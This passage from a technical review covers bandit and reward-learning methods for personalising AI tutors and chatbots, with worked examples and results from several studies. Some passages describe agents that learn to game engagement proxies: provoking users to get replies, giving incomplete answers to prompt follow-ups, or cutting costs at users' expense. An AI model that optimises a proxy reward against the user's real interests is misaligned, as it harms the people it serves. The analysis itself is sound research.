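If the student writes "now I get it" after three answers, the tutor has to decide which of them deserves the credit, which is known as the credit assignment problem. One compromise gives the last answer full credit, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter. Looking further ahead captures slower effects but also brings in more events unrelated to the answer. Pang and colleagues had this problem with BlenderBot. They could not train an effective classifier when they labeled each reply by how many words the user wrote in the rest of the conversation, or by how many turns remained, and the labels that worked came from the user's next message.

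Song and colleagues kept one speaking style for a whole encounter and gave one reward at the end, so they didn't have to divide the reward among several choices of style. However, each encounter supplied only one data point.

Feedback also has to be attributed to the right component. A student may press dislike because the language model got a sign wrong in the algebra, and the tutor would then lower its estimate for the step-by-step format. If the two formats contain such mistakes equally often, this only adds noise. A language model that reads the student's complaint can sometimes tell whether the mistake or the format caused the dislike, and OpenClaw-RL uses a judge model to interpret users' next messages.

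### Random errors cost data

Even a carefully built reward will often be wrong. The simplest case is a yes-or-no signal that comes out reversed with probability $q$, whatever the agent did. If the true success rate is $p$, the observed rate is

$$p' = (1-q)\,p + q\,(1-p) = q + (1-2q)\,p.$$

For two actions whose true rates differ by $D$, the $q$ at the front cancels and the observed gap is

$$D' = (1-2q)\,D.$$

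The number of observations needed to detect a gap scales with the inverse square of the gap, so these errors multiply the data needed by roughly $1/(1-2q)^2$.

Suppose the tutor's success rates are 0.7 for step-by-step answers and 0.5 for short ones. If 30% of its signals are wrong, it observes rates of 0.58 and 0.50. This shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.08, so by the formula the tutor needs $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ times as much data. To make the gap twice its standard error, it would need about 46 answers in each format with a perfect signal and about 309 with the noisy one. The ratio of these two numbers is slightly above 6.25 because outcomes vary most when the success rate is near one half. A learner can start favouring the better format well before it is this certain. Still, the simulated students in the tutoring study asked only 24 questions each, so a tutor learning from one student can tolerate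 little noise.

Compared with error-free signals, the tutor needs about 1.6 times as much data when 10% of signals are wrong and 25 times as much when 40% are wrong. When 50% are wrong, the signals contain no information.

The same factor limits regret. Gajane and colleagues proved an upper bound for two learning algorithms that is proportional to

$$\frac{\log T}{D\,(p_{00}+p_{11}-1)^2}$$

for each inferior action, where $p_{00}$ and $p_{11}$ are the probabilities that the signal reports a failure and a success correctly. With symmetric errors both equal $1-q$, and the squared term becomes $(1-2q)^2$. They were interested in errors that a user's device adds on purpose, so that no single report reveals what the person really thought. If the device reverses about 27% of likes and dislikes, any report is at most 2.7 times as likely under one true opinion as under the other. The agent then needs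 about 4.7 times as much feedback, which is a heavy cost when it learns from only one person.

### Errors that depend on the action do more harm

Errors that affect one format more than another are worse, because they can reverse the ranking. Suppose a student who is happy with a step-by-step answer often closes the chat and works through it on paper. The tutor misses 40% of those successes but records every success with a short answer. It then observes

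$$0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$$

for step-by-step answers and 0.50 for short ones, and it concludes that the student prefers short answers. More data makes both figures more precise and so confirms the wrong choice. With these success rates, the ranking reverses as soon as the tutor misses more than 29% of step-by-step successes.

Such errors are probably common in conversation. A clarifying question nearly always gets a reply, so a reward for replies favours agents that ask questions, whether or not the user wanted them. A reward for quick replies penalises long answers because they take longer to read.

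Comparing a signal with the student's own baseline doesn't help, because the tutor subtracts the same amount for both formats. Giving each format its own baseline would be worse, because it would also remove the real difference the tutor is meant to detect.

The tutor can undo the error if it knows the error's size. For example, dividing 0.42 by 0.6 gives back 0.7. Gajane and colleagues built this correction into Thompson sampling: for each action, the learner draws a plausible rate of observed successes, converts it to a true rate using that action's known error, and picks the action with the highest result. The error can differ completely between actions, but for each action, a higher true rate must either always raise the observed rate or always lower it. According to *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023), the correction also works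 when the errors change over time, as long as the learner knows the current errors.

Error rates are known when a device adds noise on purpose, but not when a student quietly closes the chat, so the tutor would have to estimate the miss rate. It could ask for a rating after a random sample of answers in each format and check how often its other signals had missed a success. A rough estimate may be enough, since in this example any assumed miss rate above 16% puts step-by-step answers back in the lead. But the tutor could also overcorrect, and it would have much less room for error if the two formats were closely matched.

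### Two comparisons of rewards

A 2023 experiment with BlenderBot shows how the choice of signal affects a chatbot's behaviour. Pang and colleagues tested six signals from the user's next message, using a separate classifier for each to pick BlenderBot's replies. Paid judges compared these replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and a language model checked both sets for unwanted behaviour. Its judgements matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

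| What counted as a good reply | Wins minus losses (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal (usual replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| At least 5 words, tone not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
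| At least 5 words, positive tone | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Judges liked replies chosen to draw long answers from users about as much as those chosen to draw joyful ones, but the replies chosen for joy were controversial half as often (8.5% against 17.0%). The researchers suggest that a bot rewarded whenever the user answers may provoke the user to get another answer. Each percentage comes from 200 replies, so a difference of three or four points, such as the rise in unfriendly replies from 9.0% to 12.5%, could be chance. The fall in controversial replies is less likely to be chance.

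The bot also asked for information more often with every signal. Part of this increase is unrelated to users, because choosing the candidate that BlenderBot rated most probable already raised the share of responses asking for information to 43%. Some of the remaining increase may occur because any reward for getting user replies favors questions.

The three conditions on tone also required at least five words, partly because the tone classifiers were unreliable on very short messages. The classifiers that chose the replies predicted their own labels correctly only 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they still improved the average reply. When the researchers left out chosen replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the long-answer signal's lead grew from 12 to about 16 points. This suggests filtering out bad behaviour separately rather than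 relying on one engagement signal to prevent it.

BlenderBot did not keep learning during this experiment. The robot that Song and colleagues installed in a Japanese shopping mall did. It was 28 centimetres tall, stood next to the floor map and gave directions, with a GPT-4 model writing its words. Over 12 days it used Thompson sampling to choose among six speaking styles, combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. The researchers ran it separately with three rewards:

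- a satisfaction rating of at least 6 out of 7 (480 encounters)
- a proper ending, with thanks or a goodbye (480 encounters)
- a conversation in which the visitor spoke at least twice (467 encounters)

The robot learned to speak differently under each reward. When rewarded by ratings, it used normal-speed, detailed speech in half of all encounters, although normal-speed, concise speech ended with the highest success rate, 63.3%. When rewarded for a proper ending, normal-speed, concise speech did best, at 39.2%. When rewarded for longer conversations, the best styles were fast and detailed (59.8%) and slow and concise (59.6%).

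The conflict is clearest with fast, detailed speech. This style succeeded in 70 of 117 encounters when the robot was trying to keep people talking, but in none of 8 when it was trying to bring conversations to a proper close. It was tried only 8 times for the second goal because Thompson sampling soon stopped choosing a style that kept failing.

The exact rankings are less certain than the contrast. The three rewards ran at different times and on two floors, so the visitors may have differed. Under the reward for proper endings, four styles had success rates between 33% and 39%, too close to name a clear winner. The researchers also tested random choice, but mostly on holidays, and decided the comparison would be unfair. The study therefore doesn't show how much the learning helped. For two of the rewards, the robot relied on three of the researchers, who watched the video live and voted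 on whether each encounter had succeeded.

All visitors also shared one policy. The choice of reward matters at least as much for a per-user model, because there are no other users to average out its effects. A tutor rewarded for conversations that end cleanly would tend to give short answers to a student who says thanks and leaves. A tutor rewarded for follow-up questions might start to give incomplete answers.

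### Inferring what each user's reactions mean

In both studies, the researchers decided in advance what a reaction meant and applied that meaning to everyone. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt this approach in recommender systems. It cites one study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and another in which people clicked 15% of the time on news articles they strongly disliked.

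Interaction-grounded learning tries to infer the meaning from the interaction itself. The agent sees a situation, acts and observes a reaction $y$, such as a message or a gesture, but never sees the reward. In the original version, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, had the agent search for two things together: a policy $\pi$ and a decoder $\psi$ that turns each reaction into a score between 0 and 1. It looks for the pair whose decoded reward is furthest above that of acting at random. If reactions depend only on whether the user was satisfied, this difference equals

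$$\bigl[V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{random}})\bigr]\times\bigl[\mathbb{E}(\psi \mid r=1) - \mathbb{E}(\psi \mid r=0)\bigr],$$

where $V$ is a policy's true average reward. The second bracket measures how well the decoder separates successes from failures. For a decoder that is wrong with probability $q$ in both directions, it equals $1-2q$, the same shrinkage as before. A mediocre decoder therefore slows learning but leaves the ranking of policies intact. That holds only because the assumption about reactions rules out errors that depend on the action.

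The formula has a second solution, in which the decoder reads every reaction backwards and the policy is the worst one. Both brackets are then negative, so their product is still positive. Xie and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that random actions usually fail, so that a policy's success rate can rise further above the random policy's than it can fall below it. The two-format tutor doesn't meet this condition, because choosing at random succeeds 60% of the time, while the best policy succeeds 70% of the time and the worst 50%.

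The assumption that everyone reacts alike is also too strong for personalisation. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets reactions vary with the action, but not with the situation or the user. Maghakian and colleagues instead let each user react in their own way, as long as that user reacts the same way to every action that satisfies them equally.

The method tries to guess the action from the reaction. Suppose a tutor picks among six styles at random, so each has a probability of one sixth. If half of a student's "hm, ok" messages follow the step-by-step style, seeing "hm, ok" raises the probability of that style from one sixth to one half. The method assumes that the style affects the message only through the student's satisfaction, so the message must contain information about that satisfaction. It treats a reaction as meaningful when the reaction makes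 the chosen action more than twice as likely as before. This rule relies on users being indifferent to most actions that the agent might choose at random.

A reply such as "Hm, ok" might still express strong dislike. The researchers noticed this problem in production data, where a version that recognised only satisfied and unsatisfied users sometimes optimised for plainly negative reactions. They added a third state, indifference, and used a reaction known to be negative, such as a dislike, to distinguish unsatisfied users from satisfied ones. On data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, the two-state version received about 34% more dislikes than the existing system, which used a hand-designed reward. The three-state version showed no clear difference from the existing system in clicks, likes or dislikes. Matching a hand-designed reward without the manual work is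 useful, but each user in these evaluations reacted only once. The method learned how kinds of users react and did not follow one person over time.

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first mathematical guarantee for learning from personal reactions. Among other conditions, it requires the available actions to have an average success rate below 50%. The tutor's two formats average 60%, and adding more formats wouldn't help if most of them also worked. The condition is reasonable for recommendations, most of which people ignore, but a competent assistant will usually violate it.

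Their chat experiment was designed to meet the condition. Each of 20,000 questions had one good answer from a large language model and four bad ones from a much smaller model. Another language model wrote the users' reactions and was instructed to make them sound satisfied or dissatisfied. The agent used 10,000 questions to learn what the reactions meant and the rest to learn which answers to choose. Its true reward rose, although it never saw that reward. This shows that the method can interpret written reactions, but the experiment didn't test it on users who are polite about bad answers or don't respond to good ones.

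*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to conversations in which the user reacts only at the end. The agent first practises reaching each possible final situation. It then tries random actions there to learn what the reactions mean, and finally works out which earlier choices lead to good endings. The guarantee assumes that satisfaction depends only on the last step, and that an early choice, such as asking a clarifying question, affects the conversation in the same way for every user. If every possible final action in a situation would please the user equally, the agent cannot learn that situation's value from the reactions, so the designer has to supply it.

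The agent's average reward reached 0.95 out of 1 in two-turn dialogues, in which it asked a question and then booked a restaurant or film. The dialogues came from existing collections, and a language model wrote the wrong options. The regret guarantee is also weaker than for single answers. If regret grows as fast as the proven bound allows, halving the average loss per conversation takes 16 times as many conversations, rather than the 8 times needed for single answers.

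Neither rate suits an agent that has only one person to learn from. A few explicit likes and dislikes may help such an agent more than a better decoder would. They could show which of a student's reactions are positive, so the agent would not have to assume that most answers fail.

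## Learning one user's preferences with a bandit

The less feedback the tutor has received, the more each new reward should change its next choice. A dislike matters more after four votes than after four hundred. Bandit algorithms account for this by storing the uncertainty of each reward estimate along with the estimate itself.

### Likes and dislikes for two answer styles

Suppose the student has liked three step-by-step answers and disliked one, and has liked one short answer and disliked one. Each style has a true like rate, the share of such answers the student would like in the long run. The tutor can represent its uncertainty about that rate with a Beta distribution, a curve that gives the plausibility of every value from 0 to 1. Beta(α, β) has a mean of α/(α+β) and gets narrower as α+β grows. The tutor starts each style at Beta(1, 1), which is flat, then adds 1 to α for each like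 and 1 to β for each dislike. The distributions are now Beta(4, 2) for step-by-step answers, with a mean of 0.67, and Beta(2, 2) for short ones, with a mean of 0.50.

A tutor that always picked the higher mean would choose step-by-step. Thompson sampling instead draws one plausible like rate from each curve and picks the style with the higher draw. Step-by-step wins with probability

$$\int_0^1 20x^3(1-x)\,\bigl(3x^2-2x^3\bigr)\,dx = \frac{5}{7}.$$

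Here $20x^3(1-x)$ is the height of the step-by-step curve at $x$, and $3x^2-2x^3$ is the probability that the rate for short answers is below $x$. The student therefore gets a step-by-step answer about 71% of the time. This is also the probability, given the votes and the flat starting point, that the student likes step-by-step answers more often than short ones.

If the student dislikes the next step-by-step answer, that belief becomes Beta(4, 3). Its mean falls to 0.57, and the chance of choosing step-by-step falls to 25/42, or about 60%. If the student had instead disliked a short answer, the chance of choosing step-by-step would have risen to 5/6. After 300 likes and 100 dislikes for step-by-step answers, one more dislike would lower their mean only from 0.749 to 0.747.

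In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) trace the method to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials and show how it directs exploration. In one example, an agent has tried two actions 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Trying the second action again would be a waste because it is almost certainly worse than the first, but the third might still be the best. A simpler rule that explores at random would try the second and third equally often.

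The update needs a yes-or-no reward, but a reward built from several signals can be any number in a range. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a standard fix for rewards between 0 and 1, which is to record a success with probability equal to the reward and a failure otherwise. A reward of −0.875 on a scale from −1 to 1 becomes 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the tutor would record a like with a probability of about 6% and a dislike otherwise. This preserves the average reward but adds noise, which is a problem when one person supplies all the data.

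The flat starting point also matters, since it counts as one imaginary like and one imaginary dislike for each style. Russo and colleagues found in simulations that a starting belief matched to the plausible rates reduces regret. Such a belief can come from other users' data.

### Sharing evidence across situations

The tutor also needs to allow for the kind of question. It could keep a separate Beta belief for every combination of question and format, but then a like for a step-by-step computation would reveal nothing about step-by-step definitions. A linear model shares the evidence by describing each choice with a list of features $\phi(x,a)$ and predicting the reward as a weighted sum:

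$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid x_t, a_t] = \phi(x_t,a_t)^\top\theta.$$

The vector $\theta$ holds this student's preferences. In a small version, each format has two weights, one that always applies and one that applies only to computation questions. The predicted reward for answering a definition question step by step is the first weight for that format, and for a computation question it is the sum of both weights.

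The tutor's belief about $\theta$ is a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which records how uncertain the weights are and how their errors are related. The update is easier to write with the precision $\Lambda=\Sigma^{-1}$ and the vector $h=\Lambda\mu$:

$$\Lambda_{t+1}=\Lambda_t+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\phi_t\phi_t^\top,\qquad h_{t+1}=h_t+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\phi_t r_t,\qquad \mu_{t+1}=\Lambda_{t+1}^{-1}h_{t+1}.$$

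The noise variance $\sigma^2$ controls how much each reward counts. A designer can raise it on turns with weak evidence.

Suppose all four weights start at 0 with variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and a like counts as a reward of 1. The student likes a step-by-step answer to a computation question. Both step-by-step weights rise to 1/3, because the student may like steps in general or only for computations. The predicted reward rises to 0.67 for step-by-step computations and 0.33 for step-by-step definitions, while the predictions for short answers stay at 0.

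Linear Thompson sampling draws a whole preference vector and acts as if it were correct:

$$\tilde\theta_t\sim\mathcal N(\mu_t,\nu^2\Sigma_t),\qquad a_t=\arg\max_a\ \phi(x_t,a)^\top\tilde\theta_t.$$

The scale $\nu$ controls how widely the draws vary. With $\nu=1$, the tutor would have a 66% chance of choosing step-by-step for the next computation question and a 60% chance for the next definition.

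An upper-confidence rule adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of drawing at random:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\ \Bigl[\phi(x_t,a)^\top\mu_t+\beta\sqrt{\phi(x_t,a)^\top\Sigma_t\,\phi(x_t,a)}\Bigr].$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the predicted reward. After that single like, the bandit would favour step-by-step for both kinds of question with $\beta=1$ and the untried short format for both with $\beta=2$.

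Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026), in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, set out the value of $\beta$ that the standard proof requires:

$$\beta_t=\sqrt{\lambda}\,B+R\sqrt{d\,\ln\frac{1+t/\lambda}{\delta}},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights, $\lambda$ the starting precision, $B$ a limit on the length of $\theta$, $R$ the noise scale and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. For the small tutor after 24 questions, with $\lambda$, $B$ and $R$ equal to 1 and $\delta$ equal to 0.05, this gives about 6. Suppose all 24 questions were definitions, and the student would like 80% of step-by-step answers and 50% of short ones. With a bonus that large, the tutor would still give about eight short answers. A designer who wants quick adaptation would therefore choose a smaller $\beta$ and give up the guarantee.

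Kitamura and colleagues prefer random draws partly because the bonus is hard to maximise over a very large set of actions. That hardly matters for an agent with 2 or 18 options, which can score them all. More usefully, Thompson sampling gives several actions a real chance of selection, whereas the upper-confidence rule always makes the same choice from the same data. Designers can later use Thompson sampling's selection probabilities to estimate how another policy would have performed.

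### What a regret bound promises one user

A regret bound limits how fast total regret can grow with the number of turns $T$. For Thompson sampling with $K$ separate actions and Beta beliefs, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* gives a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per turn approaches zero.

For a student with 24 questions, the bound is almost uninformative. With two formats, $\sqrt{2\cdot 24\cdot\ln 24}$ is about 12, and the true bound is a constant times this. If the formats' like rates are 0.8 and 0.5, choosing the worse one every time would yield only 7.2 fewer expected likes than always choosing the better one, and choosing at random would yield 3.6 fewer.

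In linear models, the bounds also depend on the number of weights, $d$. Upper-confidence rules have regret of order $d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and on some problems no method can do better. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2012) gives a bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for Thompson sampling, a factor of $\sqrt d$ worse.

The extra factor arises because theorists widen the distribution that the algorithm draws from. The usual proof requires the random draw to overestimate the best action's value reasonably often, and with many weights an ordinary draw may rarely do so. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) show in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* that this widening amounts to counting each observation as only a fraction $\alpha$ of an observation. To get the $d^{3/2}$ bound they set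 $\alpha$ to $1/d$, so a tutor with four weights would treat each like as a quarter of a like. They also prove a matching lower bound for this choice, so a better proof could not remove the extra $\sqrt d$ while the widening stays.

The widening is not always necessary. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, proved that ordinary Thompson sampling achieves regret of order $d\sqrt T$ when the available actions form a smooth, rounded set, such as a ball. A short list of answer styles isn't such a set, so the result doesn't cover the tutor. On some other sets, ordinary Thompson sampling can get stuck on a "trap", an action that loses reward and provides no information. A default reply whose value is assumed to be known could be a trap, because choosing it would leave every estimate unchanged.

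The linear bounds above hold with high probability for every preference vector within the stated limits, so they cover a student with unusual tastes. Bayesian bounds average regret over users drawn from the starting belief, and the average can be good even if results are poor for users who are unlikely under that belief. Both kinds assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features and that $\theta$ stays the same. They also measure regret in the designer's reward, so an agent can have low regret and still behave wrongly if that reward favours the wrong behaviour.

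Jin and colleagues calculate that the number of rounds needed for the Thompson bound to guarantee an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ per round grows as $d^3/\varepsilon^2$. Without constants and logarithms, guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.1 takes 6,400 rounds with four weights and about 1.6 billion with the 254 weights in their largest example. These are worst-case figures, and a real learner may do much better. Abeille and colleagues note that randomised methods have outperformed upper-confidence rules in practice despite their weaker guarantees. Still, the cubic growth is a reason to keep a per-user model small. Jin and colleagues suggest an optional version that starts with only the features most likely to matter to that user. It learns faster but can never correct errors caused by the features it leaves out.

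### Choosing between two answers

Some users find it easier to choose between two answers than to rate one. The usual model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score $f$ and sets

$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[f(a)-f(b)]}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the student is equally likely to pick either. If one score is higher by 1, the student picks that answer 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a harsh student and a generous one can make the same choices. But a choice doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were useless.

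With linear scores, the difference in score between answers $a$ and $b$ is $[\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)]^\top\theta$. Any feature the two answers share cancels out, so comparing two step-by-step answers can't reveal whether the student likes steps. The belief about $\theta$ is no longer exactly Gaussian, but the learner can approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights.

A dueling bandit chooses which pair of answers to show next. It learns little from a pair it can already rank confidently. In the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison adds precision in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. For the same pair of feature lists, a comparison predicted at 50–50 therefore adds about five times as much precision as one predicted at 95–5. But the student has to read both answers, so a weak answer wastes some of the student's time even when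 it loses. One compromise is to pair the answer that currently looks best with one that has a less certain score but might be better.

### When tastes change

So far, every vote has counted equally, however old it is, which is right if the student's preferences are fixed. But a student who wanted every step in September may want only the final formula by exam week, and many old likes would then make the tutor slow to adapt.

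The simplest solution is to use only the most recent votes, such as those from the last 20 turns. Russo and colleagues also describe a gradual version, in which every turn moves each belief a fraction $\gamma$ of the way back to a baseline before adding the new vote:

$$\alpha\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\alpha+\gamma\bar\alpha+r_t,\qquad \beta\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\beta+\gamma\bar\beta+(1-r_t).$$

For styles the tutor did not use on that turn, the last term in each update drops out. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1, the baseline is Beta(1, 1), and the tutor stops giving step-by-step answers after reaching Beta(4, 2). Seven turns later, the belief is about Beta(2.4, 1.5), so more than half of the evidence is gone. The wider distribution makes Thompson sampling more likely to try step-by-step answers again. The general form of the rule also applies to a linear model, where it moves $\Lambda$ and $h$ back towards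 their baseline values before each update.

Forgetting also limits the precision of the tutor's estimates. Even if the tutor uses one style on every turn, its evidence about that style never exceeds the equivalent of $1/\gamma$ votes beyond the baseline. With $\gamma=0.1$, that is ten votes, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.13 around a like rate of 0.7, so the tutor would never stop offering a slightly worse style. With $\gamma=0.01$, the value Russo and colleagues used to simulate drifting preferences, a student's first vote would still have almost 80% of its weight after 24 questions. In that simulation, forgetting led to lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, but no algorithm can guarantee that regret will vanish when preferences keep drifting.

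When there is little data about a user, modeling the cause of a preference change may work better than forgetting old data. If a student wants short answers only near exams, a feature for exam week lets the tutor keep both preferences and switch between them. Forgetting is more useful when the cause is unknown, including when the agent's own answers have changed what the user likes.

### FABLE: a bandit around a frozen agent

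Some methods called "contextual bandits" don't learn online about individual users. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* trains one record selector on data from many users and rewards it for making a known reference answer more probable. By contrast, FABLE, which Jin and colleagues presented in August 2026, keeps a separate Gaussian belief for each user and updates it after each request.

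Each FABLE action $a=(m,\tau,s)$ combines choices about how to use memory, how to gather information and how to respond. The main experiment used 18 combinations. Half let the agent use the whole conversation, and the other half let it use only the current turn. The response could be direct, concise or guided. A larger catalogue, with six tools or ways of asking and six response styles, has 180 combinations and the 254 weights mentioned above.

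The features include single options, pairs of options, and some options paired with the type or needs of the request. FABLE leaves out weights for specific triples because they would bring it close to learning every combination separately.

FABLE also doesn't learn the whole reward from scratch. It models the expected feedback as

$$\mathbb{E}[y_t]=b(x_t,a_t)-\lambda\,\text{cost}(a_t)+\phi(x_t,a_t)^\top\theta,$$

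where $b$ is a fixed default score for sensible behaviour and $\lambda$ sets how heavily costs count. The vector $\theta$ describes only how this user departs from those defaults. In the published catalogue, searching the web earns a default score of 0.18 when the request clearly needs outside information, and it costs 0.08. If no other default or cost applies and $\lambda$ is 1, the reference score is 0.10. Feedback of 0.60 then leaves 0.50 for the learner to explain, and the Gaussian update uses that number in place of the raw reward. If the defaults suit the user, $\theta$ is close to zero and there is little to learn.

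Jin and colleagues proved that FABLE's regret after $n$ rounds is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This regret compares each choice with the best permitted action in the situation that arose, so it doesn't count the harm if an early choice leads the conversation somewhere worse. The theorem requires the widened draws described earlier, with $\nu_t=\sqrt{9d\ln(t/\delta)}$. For 254 weights, 20 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, this multiplies the standard deviations by about 117. The choices would then be close to random, so the guarantee is of little use for predicting performance on a user's first 20 requests.

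The main experiment used tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent uses software tools to help a customer. The feedback did not come from the customer's reactions. A formula computed it after each task:

$$y=2\,(0.75\,R+0.25\,A)-1-0.2\,c,$$

with the result cut off at −1 and 1. Here $R$ is the benchmark's own score for the task, $A$ measures how well the answer's length fitted the assigned profile (concise or explanatory), and $c$ is the cost of the action. The personalised reward in the results is the same number rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so FABLE learned from the measure that the researchers later used to judge it.

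After the learning tasks, Jin and colleagues froze each learner and tested it on 20 new tasks in each of four domains, repeating this with three random seeds.

| System | Personalised reward | Preference alignment | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host agent alone | 0.563 | 0.435 | 0.608 |
| Fixed default and cost scores | 0.558 | 0.463 | 0.596 |
| FABLE, not told the preference in advance | 0.569 | 0.553 | 0.583 |
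| FABLE, told in advance but never updated | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.625 |
| Full FABLE | 0.640 | 0.717 | 0.625 |

Full FABLE raised personalised reward by 0.077 over the host agent (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.127) and preference alignment by 0.281 (0.210 to 0.354). Its effect on task success is uncertain. The estimated gain was 0.017 (−0.046 to 0.079), and the interval includes losses larger than the two percentage points the researchers had set as acceptable. Success rose from 48% to 62% in the telecom domain and fell from 85% to 73% in the airline domain.

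Most of the gain in alignment came from giving FABLE the preference before the first task. Online learning added 0.024 (0.003 to 0.045) over the version that never updated, and its effect on personalised reward was indistinguishable from zero. The bandit update may not account for all of the 0.024, because full FABLE also writes a preference into the host's stored notes once the statistical evidence for it is strong enough. A version that updated but did not write these notes scored 0.686, slightly below the one that never updated. The version that started without the preference gives better evidence of learning. It reached 0.553, against 0.463 for the fixed scores, although its results varied considerably between runs.

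The feedback formula helps explain why the updates added so little. Task success can change the feedback by 1.5, while the fit to the profile can change it by at most 0.5. With about 61% of tasks succeeding, success and failure alone give the feedback a standard deviation of about 0.73. A learner would need about 17 tasks in each style for even the largest possible effect of style to be twice its standard error, but it had about ten tasks per profile in each domain.

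FABLE seemed to learn faster from cleaner feedback. In a separate test with 20 factual questions, it chose only whether to search the web, and the reward was 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. It chose correctly 18 times, including all of the last ten, compared with 14 times for a version without updates. With only one run of 20 questions, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

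A third experiment included costs in the reward and simulated one user with preferences about how a model should explain maths problems. Updating raised FABLE's reward from 0.235 to 0.366 but lowered its alignment with the user's preferences from 0.779 to 0.711. Higher levels of each explanation property had higher costs, so the learner may have reduced costs by giving the user less of what they wanted. Putting the user's full profile in the prompt produced an alignment of 0.795. When a user can state a preference clearly, an agent may do better to follow it directly and use a bandit to learn the preferences the user left out.

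### T-POP: steering the words themselves

FABLE chooses an instruction and leaves the wording to the language model. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a dueling bandit to the wording itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, T-POP adds the model's probability for each candidate token to a score from a small neural network that represents the user's taste. It writes two answers in parallel, picking the token with the highest total for the first and adding a bonus for uncertainty to the totals for the second. The user chooses between the finished answers, and T-POP retrains the small network on all choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry model. The language model's weights stay fixed, but T-POP needs its token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

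GPT-4o simulated users who each preferred creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. On three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, a separate model scored T-POP's answers 14.7% higher on average than those from Amulet, an earlier method for steering a frozen model. Most of the improvement came within the first 20 comparisons, and scores peaked after 40 to 60. That is fast for a neural network, but each simulated user had only one simple preference. For concise answers, a plain instruction in the prompt did about as well as T-POP when GPT-4o was the judge, beating the unguided model in 86% to 91% of comparisons, against 86% to 90% for T-POP.

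Qu and colleagues also reversed some of the simulated user's choices at random. T-POP scored 0.656 with correct choices, 0.649 with 30% reversed and 0.610 with 50% reversed, while an untrained network scored 0.451. They present the small drop at 30% as evidence that T-POP tolerates noise, but much of the improvement in this test seems to have come from something other than learning what the user liked. With half of the choices reversed, the feedback contains no information, yet T-POP kept more than three quarters of its gain over the untrained network. Even with 90% reversed, which should have taught it the opposite preference, it scored 0.493, still above the untrained network.

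## Starting with a new user

FABLE's fit to its users' preferred verbosity came mostly from information the researchers gave it before the first task, and only slightly from later feedback. An agent starting with an unfamiliar user lacks this information. During this cold start, when it has little or no feedback from the user, its choices depend almost entirely on its starting belief.

A neutral starting belief favours no style, but learning from it is slow. Puech and colleagues tested a learner that treated each simulated student separately. Over 24 questions, it removed only 27% to 30% of the avoidable regret that results from showing random pairs of answers, and it did no better with its last students than with its first. A better starting belief can come from the user's answers to a few questions, a language model's prediction for that type of user, or the records of earlier users.

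### Asking the user first

The most direct way to learn a new user's preferences is to ask about them. Jin and colleagues give each answer limited weight in FABLE's starting belief so that later feedback can override it. However, a task can involve dozens of possible preferences, and few people will answer that many questions.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that asks a new user five questions and infers the user's other preferences. It first learns which preferences tend to go together from other people's complete preference profiles. In one example, a user who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions, so a single answer changes several predictions. CAPE picks each next question based on how much it expects the answer to reveal about the user overall.

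Each test problem had 20 to 30 possible preferences, and a simulated user cared about two to four of them. After the questions, a language model wrote an answer to suit the predicted profile. An answer written with no information about the user scored 0, and one written with the user's true profile scored 100. CAPE averaged 80.8 across medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, compared with 68.5 for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask the questions.

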